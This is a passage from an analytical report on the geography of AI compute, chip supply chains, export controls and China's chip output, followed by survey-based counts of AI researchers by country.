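The smuggled chips in the middle row probably explain why the customs estimate gives China about 10% and the ownership estimate gives it 5%. Chinese importers have little reason to hide US-restricted chips from their own customs officers, so those chips can appear in Chinese import data even though no seller reports them. The total inside China would be 1.4 million H100e at the low end of Epoch AI's smuggling range and 2.7 million at the high end. The match with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million is partly circular, because the figure of one million for rented compute also comes from ChinaTalk.

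On these figures, smuggled and rented chips make up 60% of what Chinese companies use. Grunewald's November 2026 estimate is lower, at "almost half". He may have assumed less renting. If legal and domestic sources supply 1.1 million H100e, smuggled and rented chips would need to total only about a million to reach a 48% share. Or the later date may explain the difference, since Chinese manufacturers had by then added most of another year's output. On either estimate, counting only the chips that Chinese companies openly own misses about half of the compute available to them.

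The rented part could shrink quickly. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or stop serving them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It also cites SemiAnalysis' count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or canceled since the rule. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train more at home and keep using foreign data centers for inference. If Washington refuses most of the licenses, China could lose the use of up to a million H100e. The chips in Malaysia would stay there, but the data centers would need new customers.

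## Who makes the chips

No country makes a leading AI chip by itself. The United States and China both depend on foreign suppliers, some of them in states that host very little compute. For example, the makers of nearly all the newest AI chips rely on machines from one Dutch company.

### From design to server

Nvidia's B300, one of the main AI chips on sale in 2026, passes through every stage of the chain. An AI chip like this is a package of several pieces of silicon. The B300 contains two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold data and feed it to the dies. Epoch AI estimates the B300's price at roughly $40,000.

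Nvidia designs its AI chips in California. AMD sells competing chips, and firms such as Broadcom and Marvell help Google and Amazon design their own. American companies supply more than 95% of AI accelerators, according to Voronoi, and most chip design software is also American.

A factory, or fab, then prints the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer, using lithography machines that project patterns of light. The OECD says in *The chip landscape* that any process labeled 5 nanometers (nm) or smaller requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. (The labels once described the size of features on the chip, but now mostly name successive generations.) ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes EUV machines. It depends on German mirrors and on light sources that its subsidiary builds in California. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light, and ASML shares that market with Nikon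 and Canon of Japan.

TSMC makes the B300's logic dies on a 4 nm process, mostly in Taiwan. It has about 90% of world capacity at 5 nm and below, according to Epoch AI, which gives a range of 85–95%. AI chips use little of this capacity. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world's fabs produced about 3.8 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm in 2025. Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips that year. If each chip needed two dies and each wafer yielded 50 good dies, Nvidia used about 180,000 wafers, or 5% of the total. Phones and computers took much of the rest. AI chip designers can outbid phone makers for wafers, though TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) describes capacity on TSMC's 3 nm lines as tight.

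TSMC has rivals. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. But these were laptop and phone processors. An AI die is several times larger, so a defect is more likely to land on it, and a process that works for phone chips can still leave most AI dies unusable.

Three companies make nearly all the HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. SK Hynix's share fell from 64% a year earlier, but Samsung's rose by more, so the two South Korean companies' combined share grew from 79% to 83%.

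The next step is advanced packaging. TSMC mounts the dies and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with thousands of fine wires, a method it calls CoWoS. Nearly all high-end AI chips use it. TSMC could process 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. IDC analyst Zeng (2026) reports that TSMC has raised its target to 125,000 a month.

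Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, then build the finished chips into servers at plants in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and Southeast Asia. These plants are much easier to move than fabs. Reliable shares by country are hard to find. Atradius, a trade credit insurer, lists China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore and South Korea among the largest exporters of AI-related goods in 2024, but the list includes trading ports and covers far more than servers. Malaysia has server plants and a long-established chip packaging industry, and Vietnam has a smaller packaging industry.

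### Why total wafer capacity misleads

The usual measure of national chip production is wafer starts per month, the largest number of wafers that a country's fabs can process. According to SemiMedia (2025), the research firm Yole Group estimates that by this measure Taiwan had 23% of the world's foundry capacity in 2024, China 21%, South Korea 19%, Japan 13% and the United States 10%. Yole expects China to lead by 2030 with 30%.

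But a wafer of simple power switches counts the same as a wafer of AI chips. The OECD's figures for September 2025, which separate chips by type, give a very different ranking.

| Type of chip | Largest capacity, in millions of 8-inch wafers a month |
|---|---|
| Power and discrete | China 6.28, Taiwan 2.42, Japan 1.60 |
| Mature logic (20 nm and above) | China 4.23, Taiwan 2.48, Japan 1.24 |
| Commodity memory | South Korea 4.58, China 2.37, Japan 2.21 |
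| Advanced logic (below 20 nm) | Taiwan 1.55, United States 0.84, China 0.39 |

The OECD counts a fab under every type of chip it can make, so the rows overlap and shouldn't be added up. It also notes that a fab built for power chips can't produce logic or memory, and that even two fabs on the same process generation may not be interchangeable. Japan has 73 companies running fabs, which together can process more than five million wafers a month, but it isn't among the top five for advanced logic.

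Even "advanced logic" is too broad a category for AI chips. TSMC's output at 3 to 5 nm in 2025 is equivalent to about 0.65 million 8-inch wafers a month (a 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area), or about two fifths of Taiwan's capacity below 20 nm. Much of the American capacity is used to make Intel's ordinary processors. The Chinese capacity includes no EUV production. The OECD warns that it probably undercounts Chinese fabs in general because reporting there is slow and incomplete.

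Memory has the same problem. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, reached 10% of the world market for DRAM, ordinary working memory, in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier. CXMT doesn't appear in Counterpoint's market-share figures for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind used in AI chips.

#### Counting by value

Measuring spending avoids treating all wafers as equal, and it changes the leader again, putting South Korea well ahead of Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on the components of their AI chips. Memory rose from 52% of the total in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15% and logic dies stayed at 13–14%. South Korean companies had 79% of the HBM market at the end of 2025, so they received about half of all component spending (0.79 × 63%). TSMC received 28–29% for logic and packaging together, though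 its part of the work is probably harder to replace.

Components account for less than half of a chip's price. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which would cost about $4,300 at $15 a gigabyte, a price Epoch AI calls very conservative. If memory is 63% of the component cost, all the components come to about $6,900. Even if the memory cost twice as much, the components would come to less than a third of the $40,000 that Nvidia charges for the chip. Nvidia keeps most of the difference.

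The US share of the broader chip industry also looks larger when sales are counted by where the company is based. IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* reports that US-based companies made 53.4% of all chip sales in 2025, more than five times the country's share of wafer capacity. Official value-added figures subtract what each producer pays its suppliers, but they can't isolate AI chips because the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) includes other electronic components and circuit boards in the industry.

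### Headquarters and territory

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data center capacity. A country has a headquarters-linked position in an element if a company based there supplies it, and a territorial position if the work happens within its borders, whoever owns the plant. Switzerland has nine headquarters-linked positions and one territorial position. Vietnam has one headquarters-linked position and four territorial ones, including the assembly and testing of chips for other firms.

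A dataset needs to record both companies and factories, because Switzerland's role comes mostly from its companies and Vietnam's mostly from the factories on its territory. But counting positions doesn't measure how important each one is. Several firms supplying the same element count as one position, and so does a worldwide monopoly. Vietnam's four territorial positions don't make it four times as important as a country whose single position is EUV lithography. Liu and Turobov also caution that neither kind of position establishes government control.

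For the B300's own chain, the two kinds of position differ most in memory and in the newest fabs.

| Step | Where the companies are based | Where the work happens |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States, over 95% | Mostly the United States |
| EUV machines | Netherlands, all | Netherlands, with German and American parts |
| Logic at 5 nm and below | Taiwan, about 90% | Mostly Taiwan, some in Arizona |
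| HBM | South Korea 83%, United States 18% | Mostly South Korea, with Micron's share largely in Asia |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan, nearly all | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Mostly Taiwan | Taiwan, Mexico, the United States, Malaysia and others |

Micron is American, but the OECD lists it among the five largest chipmakers in Japan, and the United States isn't among the top five locations for commodity memory. In Malaysia and Singapore, by contrast, foreign companies own most of the wafer capacity. As with data centers, Washington has leverage over Micron as the owner of its Japanese fabs, while Tokyo has leverage over the sites.

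### New plants in Arizona and Japan

TSMC's expansion in Arizona will change each territory's share of chip production but leave each company's share mostly unchanged. Its first fab there has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. The second was due to start receiving equipment in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). TSMC is aiming for volume production of 3 nm chips at the second fab in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC began building the fifth fab on December 4, 2026, without announcing when it will open.

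TSMC's US investment plan now totals $265 billion. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the latest $100 billion to a January 2026 trade deal with Taiwan and counts 12 facilities. Not all 12 are fabs. TSMC says six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research center are under way, but describes the further plants only as an intention.

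Once TSMC finishes the fabs it has announced, around 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. If TSMC still has 90% of the world's most advanced capacity by then, its Arizona plants will hold about 27% of the world total, and plants in Taiwan at most 63%. TrendForce forecasts that the US will have 28% of all advanced capacity by 2030, as reported in SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). The 27% and 28% figures cover different processes and companies, so their close match is partly luck, and both depend on fabs that don't exist yet.

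Most AI chips made in Arizona still have to be packaged in Taiwan. In June 2025 TrendForce relayed a report that TSMC had shipped the first Arizona chips for Apple, Nvidia and AMD there. TSMC aims to have CoWoS packaging lines in Arizona before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Until those or similar lines open, losing access to Taiwan would also halt the supply of most AI chips from Arizona. AI chip designers have to compete for the site's wafers with Apple, its largest customer according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026).

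TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to start making 3 nm chips in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028. If companies build everything they have announced, the OECD expects Japan to enter the top five for advanced logic and the United States to enter the top five for commodity memory. Companies have planned 1.71 million wafers a month of commodity memory capacity in the United States and another 2.36 million in South Korea. These planned figures are the least certain in the OECD's data, because companies often delay, shrink or cancel fabs.

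### China's output

China can do almost every step of the chip supply chain, but at lower quality or in much smaller volume. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend line, and SMIC makes logic dies for them. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to print each layer in several passes with older equipment. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

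Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, totaling 880,000 H100e, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, totaling 23 million H100e. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output would be a little under 4% of Nvidia's, or as much as 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

Memory is the main constraint, so the estimate divides Huawei's output according to the memory available for each model. In the table, the H100e figures for the two 950 models come from their rated speed, and the 910C figure is the remainder of Epoch AI's total.

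| Model | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only the third row covers Chinese-made chips with Chinese HBM, and it comes to about half a percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, when the chip reads the prompt and needs less memory bandwidth. Without the 950PR, the total is about 500,000 H100e of chips better suited to training. On the trend described earlier, one frontier run would need roughly that much at the end of 2026, so 4% of Nvidia's output is still significant. However, about three quarters of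 those 500,000 H100e depend on foreign memory.

Huawei's immature software probably widens the gap in practice. Epoch AI says DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which is often the better measure for serving models. Chips with Chinese-made HBM would have 1.4% of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026, nearly three times the equivalent figure for computing speed.

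#### Higher estimates

Past estimates of Huawei's output have tended to be too low. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department estimated that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. In December, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* used a deliberately aggressive scenario of 800,000, twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is now also 800,000.

His aggressive figure for 2026, two million Huawei chips, is therefore worth taking seriously. At the average speed in Epoch AI's mix, they would amount to about 1.2 million H100e, or 5% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute, so Cambricon and the others would bring the national total to about 1.5 million H100e, or 6% of Nvidia's output. The percentage would be lower in a comparison with all American designers, because Google and Amazon make a lot of chips too.

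Huawei's expected revenue doesn't suggest a large undercount of its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company expects $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. That would average $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips, already well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. For two million chips, the average would be $6,000. However, the revenue might not include chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud.

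#### What would raise Chinese output

The first thing that would help Huawei make more chips is more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. But Nvidia's output is growing too, and Epoch AI finds that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

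By 2028, Huawei's main problem would be shifting from memory to the chips themselves. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing speed per gigabyte, which gives a gap of nearly 200 times in total computing speed. In 2028, those factors would be 11 and 9, for a gap of about 100 times. Huawei's long-term solution is to stack logic dies, but it doesn't plan to do this in an Ascend chip until 2030.

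If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got at home in 2028, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers that implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion. In the most favorable case for Huawei that Epoch works through, China devotes 600,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, or 12–18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028.

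Illicit access to foreign fabs might matter more than any of this. McGuire writes that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in violation of US rules. Each 910C uses two dies, so that was enough for almost 1.5 million of them, about as many chips as Huawei will make in 2026.

### The power to withhold

A state can have a lot of compute without having any control over other states' compute. If the United Arab Emirates closed a large data center campus, the campus's users would lose access, but new chips would still reach other countries on schedule. South Korea had few large clusters in the census, but a halt to its exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would delay most of the world's AI chips.

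How soon a cutoff has an effect depends on the product. Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials in stock in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory to AI processors and assumes that their raw materials were mostly HBM, which implies an HBM stock of about $2.9 billion. Nvidia buys about half of the world's HBM, and the market was worth $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so it was using nearly $6 billion a quarter. At that rate, its HBM stock would have lasted six or seven weeks. Chips already in packaging would take about another eight weeks to reach customers, so sales would start to fall steeply after three or four months.

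A halt in deliveries of lithography machines would affect chip supply much more slowly. Existing fabs would keep running as long as they had spare parts and servicing, so only future capacity would suffer. TSMC's second Arizona fab will need up to a year after its first equipment arrives to reach volume production, so a missing machine might take that long to affect the chip market.

#### American rules on foreign-made goods

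The United States can block sales that other supplier states would allow. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over some goods made abroad if their makers used American technology, such as design software or factory tools. Nearly every advanced fab uses both. The rule lets Washington stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, and it allowed the December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory to cover memory from Korean factories.

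The rule makes it hard for supplier states to sell to customers Washington has barred, but it doesn't stop them from refusing customers Washington wants them to supply. South Korea can't easily offer China the HBM that Washington has forbidden, because SK Hynix and Samsung would risk losing the American tools their fabs need. However, American export law doesn't oblige a Korean company to sell to Nvidia.

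#### Stockpiles and substitutes

The HBM controls are the best test so far of what withholding can do. Chinese firms anticipated them and bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024. Huawei used much of that stock in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. If so, the controls will have taken about two years to reach full effect, and CXMT used the time to start making its own HBM. Nvidia couldn't easily stockpile in the same way, because two years' supply of the memory it uses would be more than the whole industry makes in a year.

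Refusing to sell China a product has less effect when China can use a substitute, even a worse one. The 950PR design let Huawei make 750,000 chips without HBM, though they suit fewer tasks. Gaps between countries' rules also help China get around export controls. China can't freely buy certain etching machines from the American company Lam Research, but the United States and Japan don't restrict the equivalent machines from Tokyo Electron of Japan. Most tools for bonding dies together are also uncontrolled. Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding tool, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter.

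TSMC would be harder to replace. A 2 nm fab costs more than $30 billion, according to Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026), and Nvidia would have to redesign its chips for a Samsung or Intel process. If Taiwan refused to supply American companies, they would probably rely mostly on chips they already had for the first year or two.

#### What refusal costs the supplier

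When AI hardware is scarce, a supplier loses little by refusing to sell to China, because other customers will buy whatever it doesn't sell there. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the capacity used to make 250,000 Nvidia H200s for China would almost certainly have served American customers otherwise. Memory is also scarce, and analysts cited by S&P Global (2026) expected SK Hynix's prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 265% in 2026.

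If a memory maker refused to supply the United States, Nvidia would at first lose more than the memory maker. Each B300 that Nvidia couldn't build would cost the memory maker about $4,300 in sales and Nvidia about $40,000. But Nvidia alone buys about half of the world's HBM, and no other customer could absorb that much. The US government could also respond with tariffs or withhold tools and software. ASML's main EUV customers are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the Netherlands would have to hurt both of them to hurt American AI companies.

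A supplier can cause trouble without a monopoly. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a maker of simple chips with a Dutch headquarters and a Chinese owner. China responded by blocking exports from the company's plant in Guangdong, which packages most of its chips, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The chips were cheap and other firms made similar ones, but customers couldn't switch quickly enough. Malaysia could probably cause a similar short disruption to AI server production by closing assembly plants. The disruption would last until manufacturers moved the work elsewhere, and they might not return to Malaysia.

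The effect of a chip supply cutoff depends largely on whether other suppliers join in. If South Korea alone cut off the United States, Micron would still have 18% of the world's HBM. Selling all of it to Nvidia would cover about a third of Nvidia's current needs, if Japan and Taiwan let Micron's fabs there keep exporting. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that middle powers can gain influence through partnerships built on complementary strengths. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together could stop nearly all production of leading AI chips. But the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have defense treaties with the United States, and Taiwan depends on American weapons, so the four are more likely to use that power with the United States than against it.

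## Counting AI researchers by country

AI researchers leave fewer traces than chips, which appear in customs records and company accounts, so analysts mostly count researchers through their papers. The standard method is to take everyone with a paper at one selective conference and look up where each person earned a first degree, did graduate study and now works.

### Three rounds of the same survey

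The conference is nearly always NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which accepts about a quarter of submissions. MacroPolo, then a think tank inside the Paulson Institute, used the 2019 conference to build the best-known dataset of this kind. Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee recorded each author's undergraduate university, graduate school and current employer (Paulson Institute, 2020).

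The country of a researcher's first degree stands in for country of origin. This works for most people, but it would code Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision who grew up in Sichuan, as American because she took her first degree at Princeton. The country where a researcher works can also be ambiguous. Kaiming He and his coauthors developed residual networks, a design that nearly all generative models now use, at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Their work counts as Chinese if classified by the laboratory's location, but American if classified by the company's headquarters. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) used headquarters in one chart and location in another.

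In the 2019 sample of 675 authors, 59% worked at American institutions, 11% at Chinese ones and 10% in Europe. But 29% had first degrees from China, compared with 20% from the United States, and most of the Chinese-educated authors had moved to the United States. More than half of the sample worked outside the country where they took their first degree. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that by the 2022 conference this share had fallen to 42%, while the share with Chinese first degrees had risen to 47%.

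MacroPolo closed in 2025, and two researchers at Carnegie China, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2025. They published the results in September 2026 as the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46–47% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
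| Working in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 34–37% | 57% | 69% |

The ranges show where publications disagree about the same conference. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the American share for 2022 as 46.4%, from the new Carnegie study, but an earlier Carnegie article put it at 42%. The American share has fallen by either 12 or 8 points since 2022, depending on which figure is used, and China overtook the United States with either figure.

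China's rise has two causes of about equal size. Multiplying the share of authors with Chinese first degrees by the share of them who work in China gives the Chinese-educated part of China's total:

$$\text{2022: } 0.46 \times 0.57 \approx 0.26 \qquad \text{2025: } 0.57 \times 0.69 \approx 0.39$$

If the proportion staying in China had remained at 57%, the second figure would have been 0.32. So roughly half of the 13-point gain came from Chinese universities producing more of the authors, and the rest from more of those authors staying to work in China. China attracts few people educated elsewhere, since those educated in China account for 39 of its 41 points. In the United States, about two thirds of the authors took their first degree in another country.

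The Carnegie Endowment also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures seem to reflect moves over whole careers rather than one year's migration. Of the 10,280 authors in the sample, about 3,500 worked in the United States and about 1,300 had taken their first degree there, a difference close to the reported gain. The study's 30-to-1 ratio also reflects moves over whole careers. It compares all the Chinese-educated authors in the United States with all the American-educated authors in China, and it was 46 to 1 in 2022.

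#### How far the 2025 sample can be trusted

The data came from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Ma and Yang processed the entries with AI tools and had people check the results. They traced 40% of the conference's 25,677 authors.

Random error in a sample that large is about one percentage point. A bigger concern is that authors with a full history on OpenReview may differ from those without one. China led by 6.4 points among authors with a full history. If the United States led by a little over 4 points among the other 60%, the two countries would be level. There is no particular reason to expect such a lead, but nothing rules it out.

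NeurIPS has grown, which makes the trend harder to interpret. It accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025, so being a NeurIPS author is much less rare than it was. If the number of authors per paper stayed about the same, the number working in the United States grew by at least 60% from 2022 to 2025, even as the American share fell, and the number in China more than tripled. These figures support the claim that China has overtaken the United States, but not the claim that the United States is losing its researchers.

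#### The Economist's counts

The Economist's separate analysis of the same conference found that 51% of the authors had started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The Carnegie figure is 57%, six points higher.

Another count, attributed to The Economist, covers only first authors, who usually did most of the work on a paper. It puts 2,152 of them in China and 1,810 in the United States, with far fewer in South Korea, Britain, Germany and Singapore. Its sample is unclear but may be the main track of NeurIPS 2025, which accepted 5,290 papers, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Carnegie total is higher, probably because it includes papers from other tracks. With one first author per paper, China and the United States would have 40.7% and 34.2% of the main track's first authors, close to the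 Carnegie shares for all authors, which are 40.6% and 34.2%.

This may mean that counting only first authors gives about the same result as counting everyone, at least for the two largest countries. But the match is suspiciously close for two independent samples, and the figures may share a source, so I would not treat them as two separate confirmations of China's lead.

The counting method can matter a lot for a small country. If a paper has a first author in Singapore and three other authors in China, counting first authors credits it entirely to Singapore. Counting every author credits one person to Singapore and three to China, and a fractional count gives Singapore a quarter of a paper.

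### Do Chinese researchers leave the United States?

The surveys describe different people at each conference, so they can't show whether individual researchers moved. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed all 100 authors in the 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere.

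That amounts to a little over 2% leaving each year, during a period of visa restrictions, pandemic travel bans and prosecutions of Chinese scientists that often failed. Many of those who stayed changed jobs. Forty-one now work for American companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology firms, and forty are professors at American universities.

With a sample of only 100 people, the true rate of staying could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. The sample also includes only people who had already established themselves in the United States, often after a doctorate, so it leaves out anyone who went home before 2019 or decided never to come. Sheehan and Zhuang think more researchers are deciding not to come, which would fit the rise in the share of Chinese-educated authors working in China. The United States seems to be keeping the researchers it has but attracting a smaller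 proportion of new ones.

A headcount also gives every departure equal weight. Of the ten who went to China, Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Another founded a different startup, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. Losing a few such people might matter more than one would infer from the 87% figure.

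A Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek appears to show the opposite. It traced the 356 people credited on the company's seven main papers up to April 2026. More than half had never had an affiliation outside China, and most of those who had trained in the United States had gone back. But Sheehan and Zhuang's group is a much better basis for estimating how many return, because a list of people who worked on DeepSeek's models will naturally contain many returnees and few people who stayed in America. The DeepSeek study is more useful as evidence that a company can build strong models with people trained almost entirely in China.

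### Totals, researchers per head and elite authors

Counts meant to cover the whole research workforce vary far more than the conference surveys do. Digital Science, a company that runs a large database of publications, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to ifeng. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* adds that the Chinese total exceeds those of the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 220,520 AI "authors and inventors" in the United States, nearly sixteen times Digital Science's figure.

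Most of that difference must come from definitions. The Stanford figures use data from Zeki, a company that looks for people through published research, data repositories and new models. The Digital Science count must be much stricter. If the Carnegie shares hold for all 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, about 8,800 of them worked in the United States. The conference would then have drawn nearly two thirds of active American AI researchers but only a fifth of the Chinese ones. It's more likely that the count misses a great many people in American companies.

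Zeki doesn't cover China, so its data can't be used to rank the two leading countries. Among the 21 countries it does cover, Singapore's rank varies greatly with the measure. The conference column below uses the first-author count for ranks and the Carnegie study for institutions. The per-head figures for South Korea and India are the totals divided by population.

| State | Authors and inventors, 2025 (rank of 21) | Per 100,000 people | At NeurIPS 2025 |
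|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6,610 (14th) | 109.5 | 6th; two universities in the top 20 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 (11th) | 110.5 | ETH Zurich out of the top institutions |
| South Korea | 5,960 (16th) | About 12 | 3rd; KAIST is third among institutions |
| India | 50,460 (2nd) | About 3.5 | No top institution |

Singapore ranks in the middle by total number of AI researchers, with about 3% as many as the United States, but second in the world per head and sixth by number of elite first authors. The per-head figure is the least useful of the three for judging what a state could contribute to frontier AI, because the number of people needed to build a model doesn't depend on the size of the country's population.

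India, by contrast, has the second-largest total in the data, but its share of NeurIPS authors fell by 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and no Indian institution was on Carnegie's list of leading institutions in either year. Many of the people Zeki counts there may be capable engineers who don't do the kind of research that NeurIPS publishes.

South Korea's total looks too low. The AI Index also reports that South Korea received 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 people in 2024, or about 7,400 altogether, yet Zeki counts fewer than 6,000 Korean authors and inventors. Part of the gap could arise because some inventors hold several patents and because Stanford HAI describes the people counted as "top" authors and inventors, but Zeki probably still misses a lot of Korean talent. Zeki also places Japan behind Singapore, which has a twentieth of Japan's population.

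Conference samples include few researchers from small countries, which makes those countries' shares imprecise. Europe's 10% of the 2019 sample was about 70 people. MacroPolo's breakdown of where top researchers in Europe worked grouped the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland, Italy and nine other countries under "Others". A country with 1% of the sample would have had about seven people in it, so two of them changing jobs could move its share by more than a quarter. The 2025 sample would include about a hundred people from such a country, which is enough to compare Singapore with Germany, but it would still include few people from most of the Gulf or Southeast Asia.

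### What conference papers miss

The people who matter most for frontier AI are among the least likely to appear in these surveys. In 2025, companies produced 87 of the 95 AI models that Epoch AI considered notable, and universities produced one. Stanford HAI finds that developers disclose the least about training for the most capable models. A researcher who spends three years improving such a model at OpenAI or Anthropic may publish nothing and therefore not be counted, while a doctoral student with one accepted paper is included. MacroPolo's samples included graduate students.

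Peking University, Tsinghua and KAIST take the first three places in the Carnegie study, ahead of Google, which was first in 2022. Google may have fallen without losing researchers, for example if it now publishes less or if the universities have grown with the conference. The rankings also depend on the method. AI World analyzed the institutions named on every accepted paper at NeurIPS 2025, and in its data Google was second, behind Tsinghua. An intern at Google might name the company on a paper and a university on OpenReview, which could explain part of the difference between the two rankings.

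Developers' own staff lists would be better evidence, but they are rare and don't agree well. According to an Economist analysis cited by ifeng, about 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. Half the people on a leaked list of the first members of Meta's Superintelligence Labs came from China. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, the share with a Chinese first degree was 38% in 2022 and has since risen by about four percentage points. A frontier developer's workforce can evidently differ considerably from its country's conference authors.

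Acceptance at a leading conference is also an uneven sign of quality. A company called SAI tried to reproduce the 168 papers that ICML, a similar conference, chose for oral presentation in 2026. These were the top 0.7% of submissions. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions and confirmed more than 80% of the claims in only eight of them. Many failures came from broken code or missing files, so the results were not necessarily false. The article also cites an OpenAI researcher as saying that people at frontier laboratories hardly read conference papers any more. But the laboratories still use papers when hiring, which is some reason to keep counting them.

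The largest gap in the data is practical experience with frontier training runs, which no public dataset counts by country. These runs keep hundreds of thousands of chips working together for months, and somebody has to notice when a run is going wrong, find the failing machines and decide whether to restart. People mostly learn this on the job at the few companies with enough chips. A researcher can write a good NeurIPS paper using only a handful of chips, and may never have worked on anything larger.

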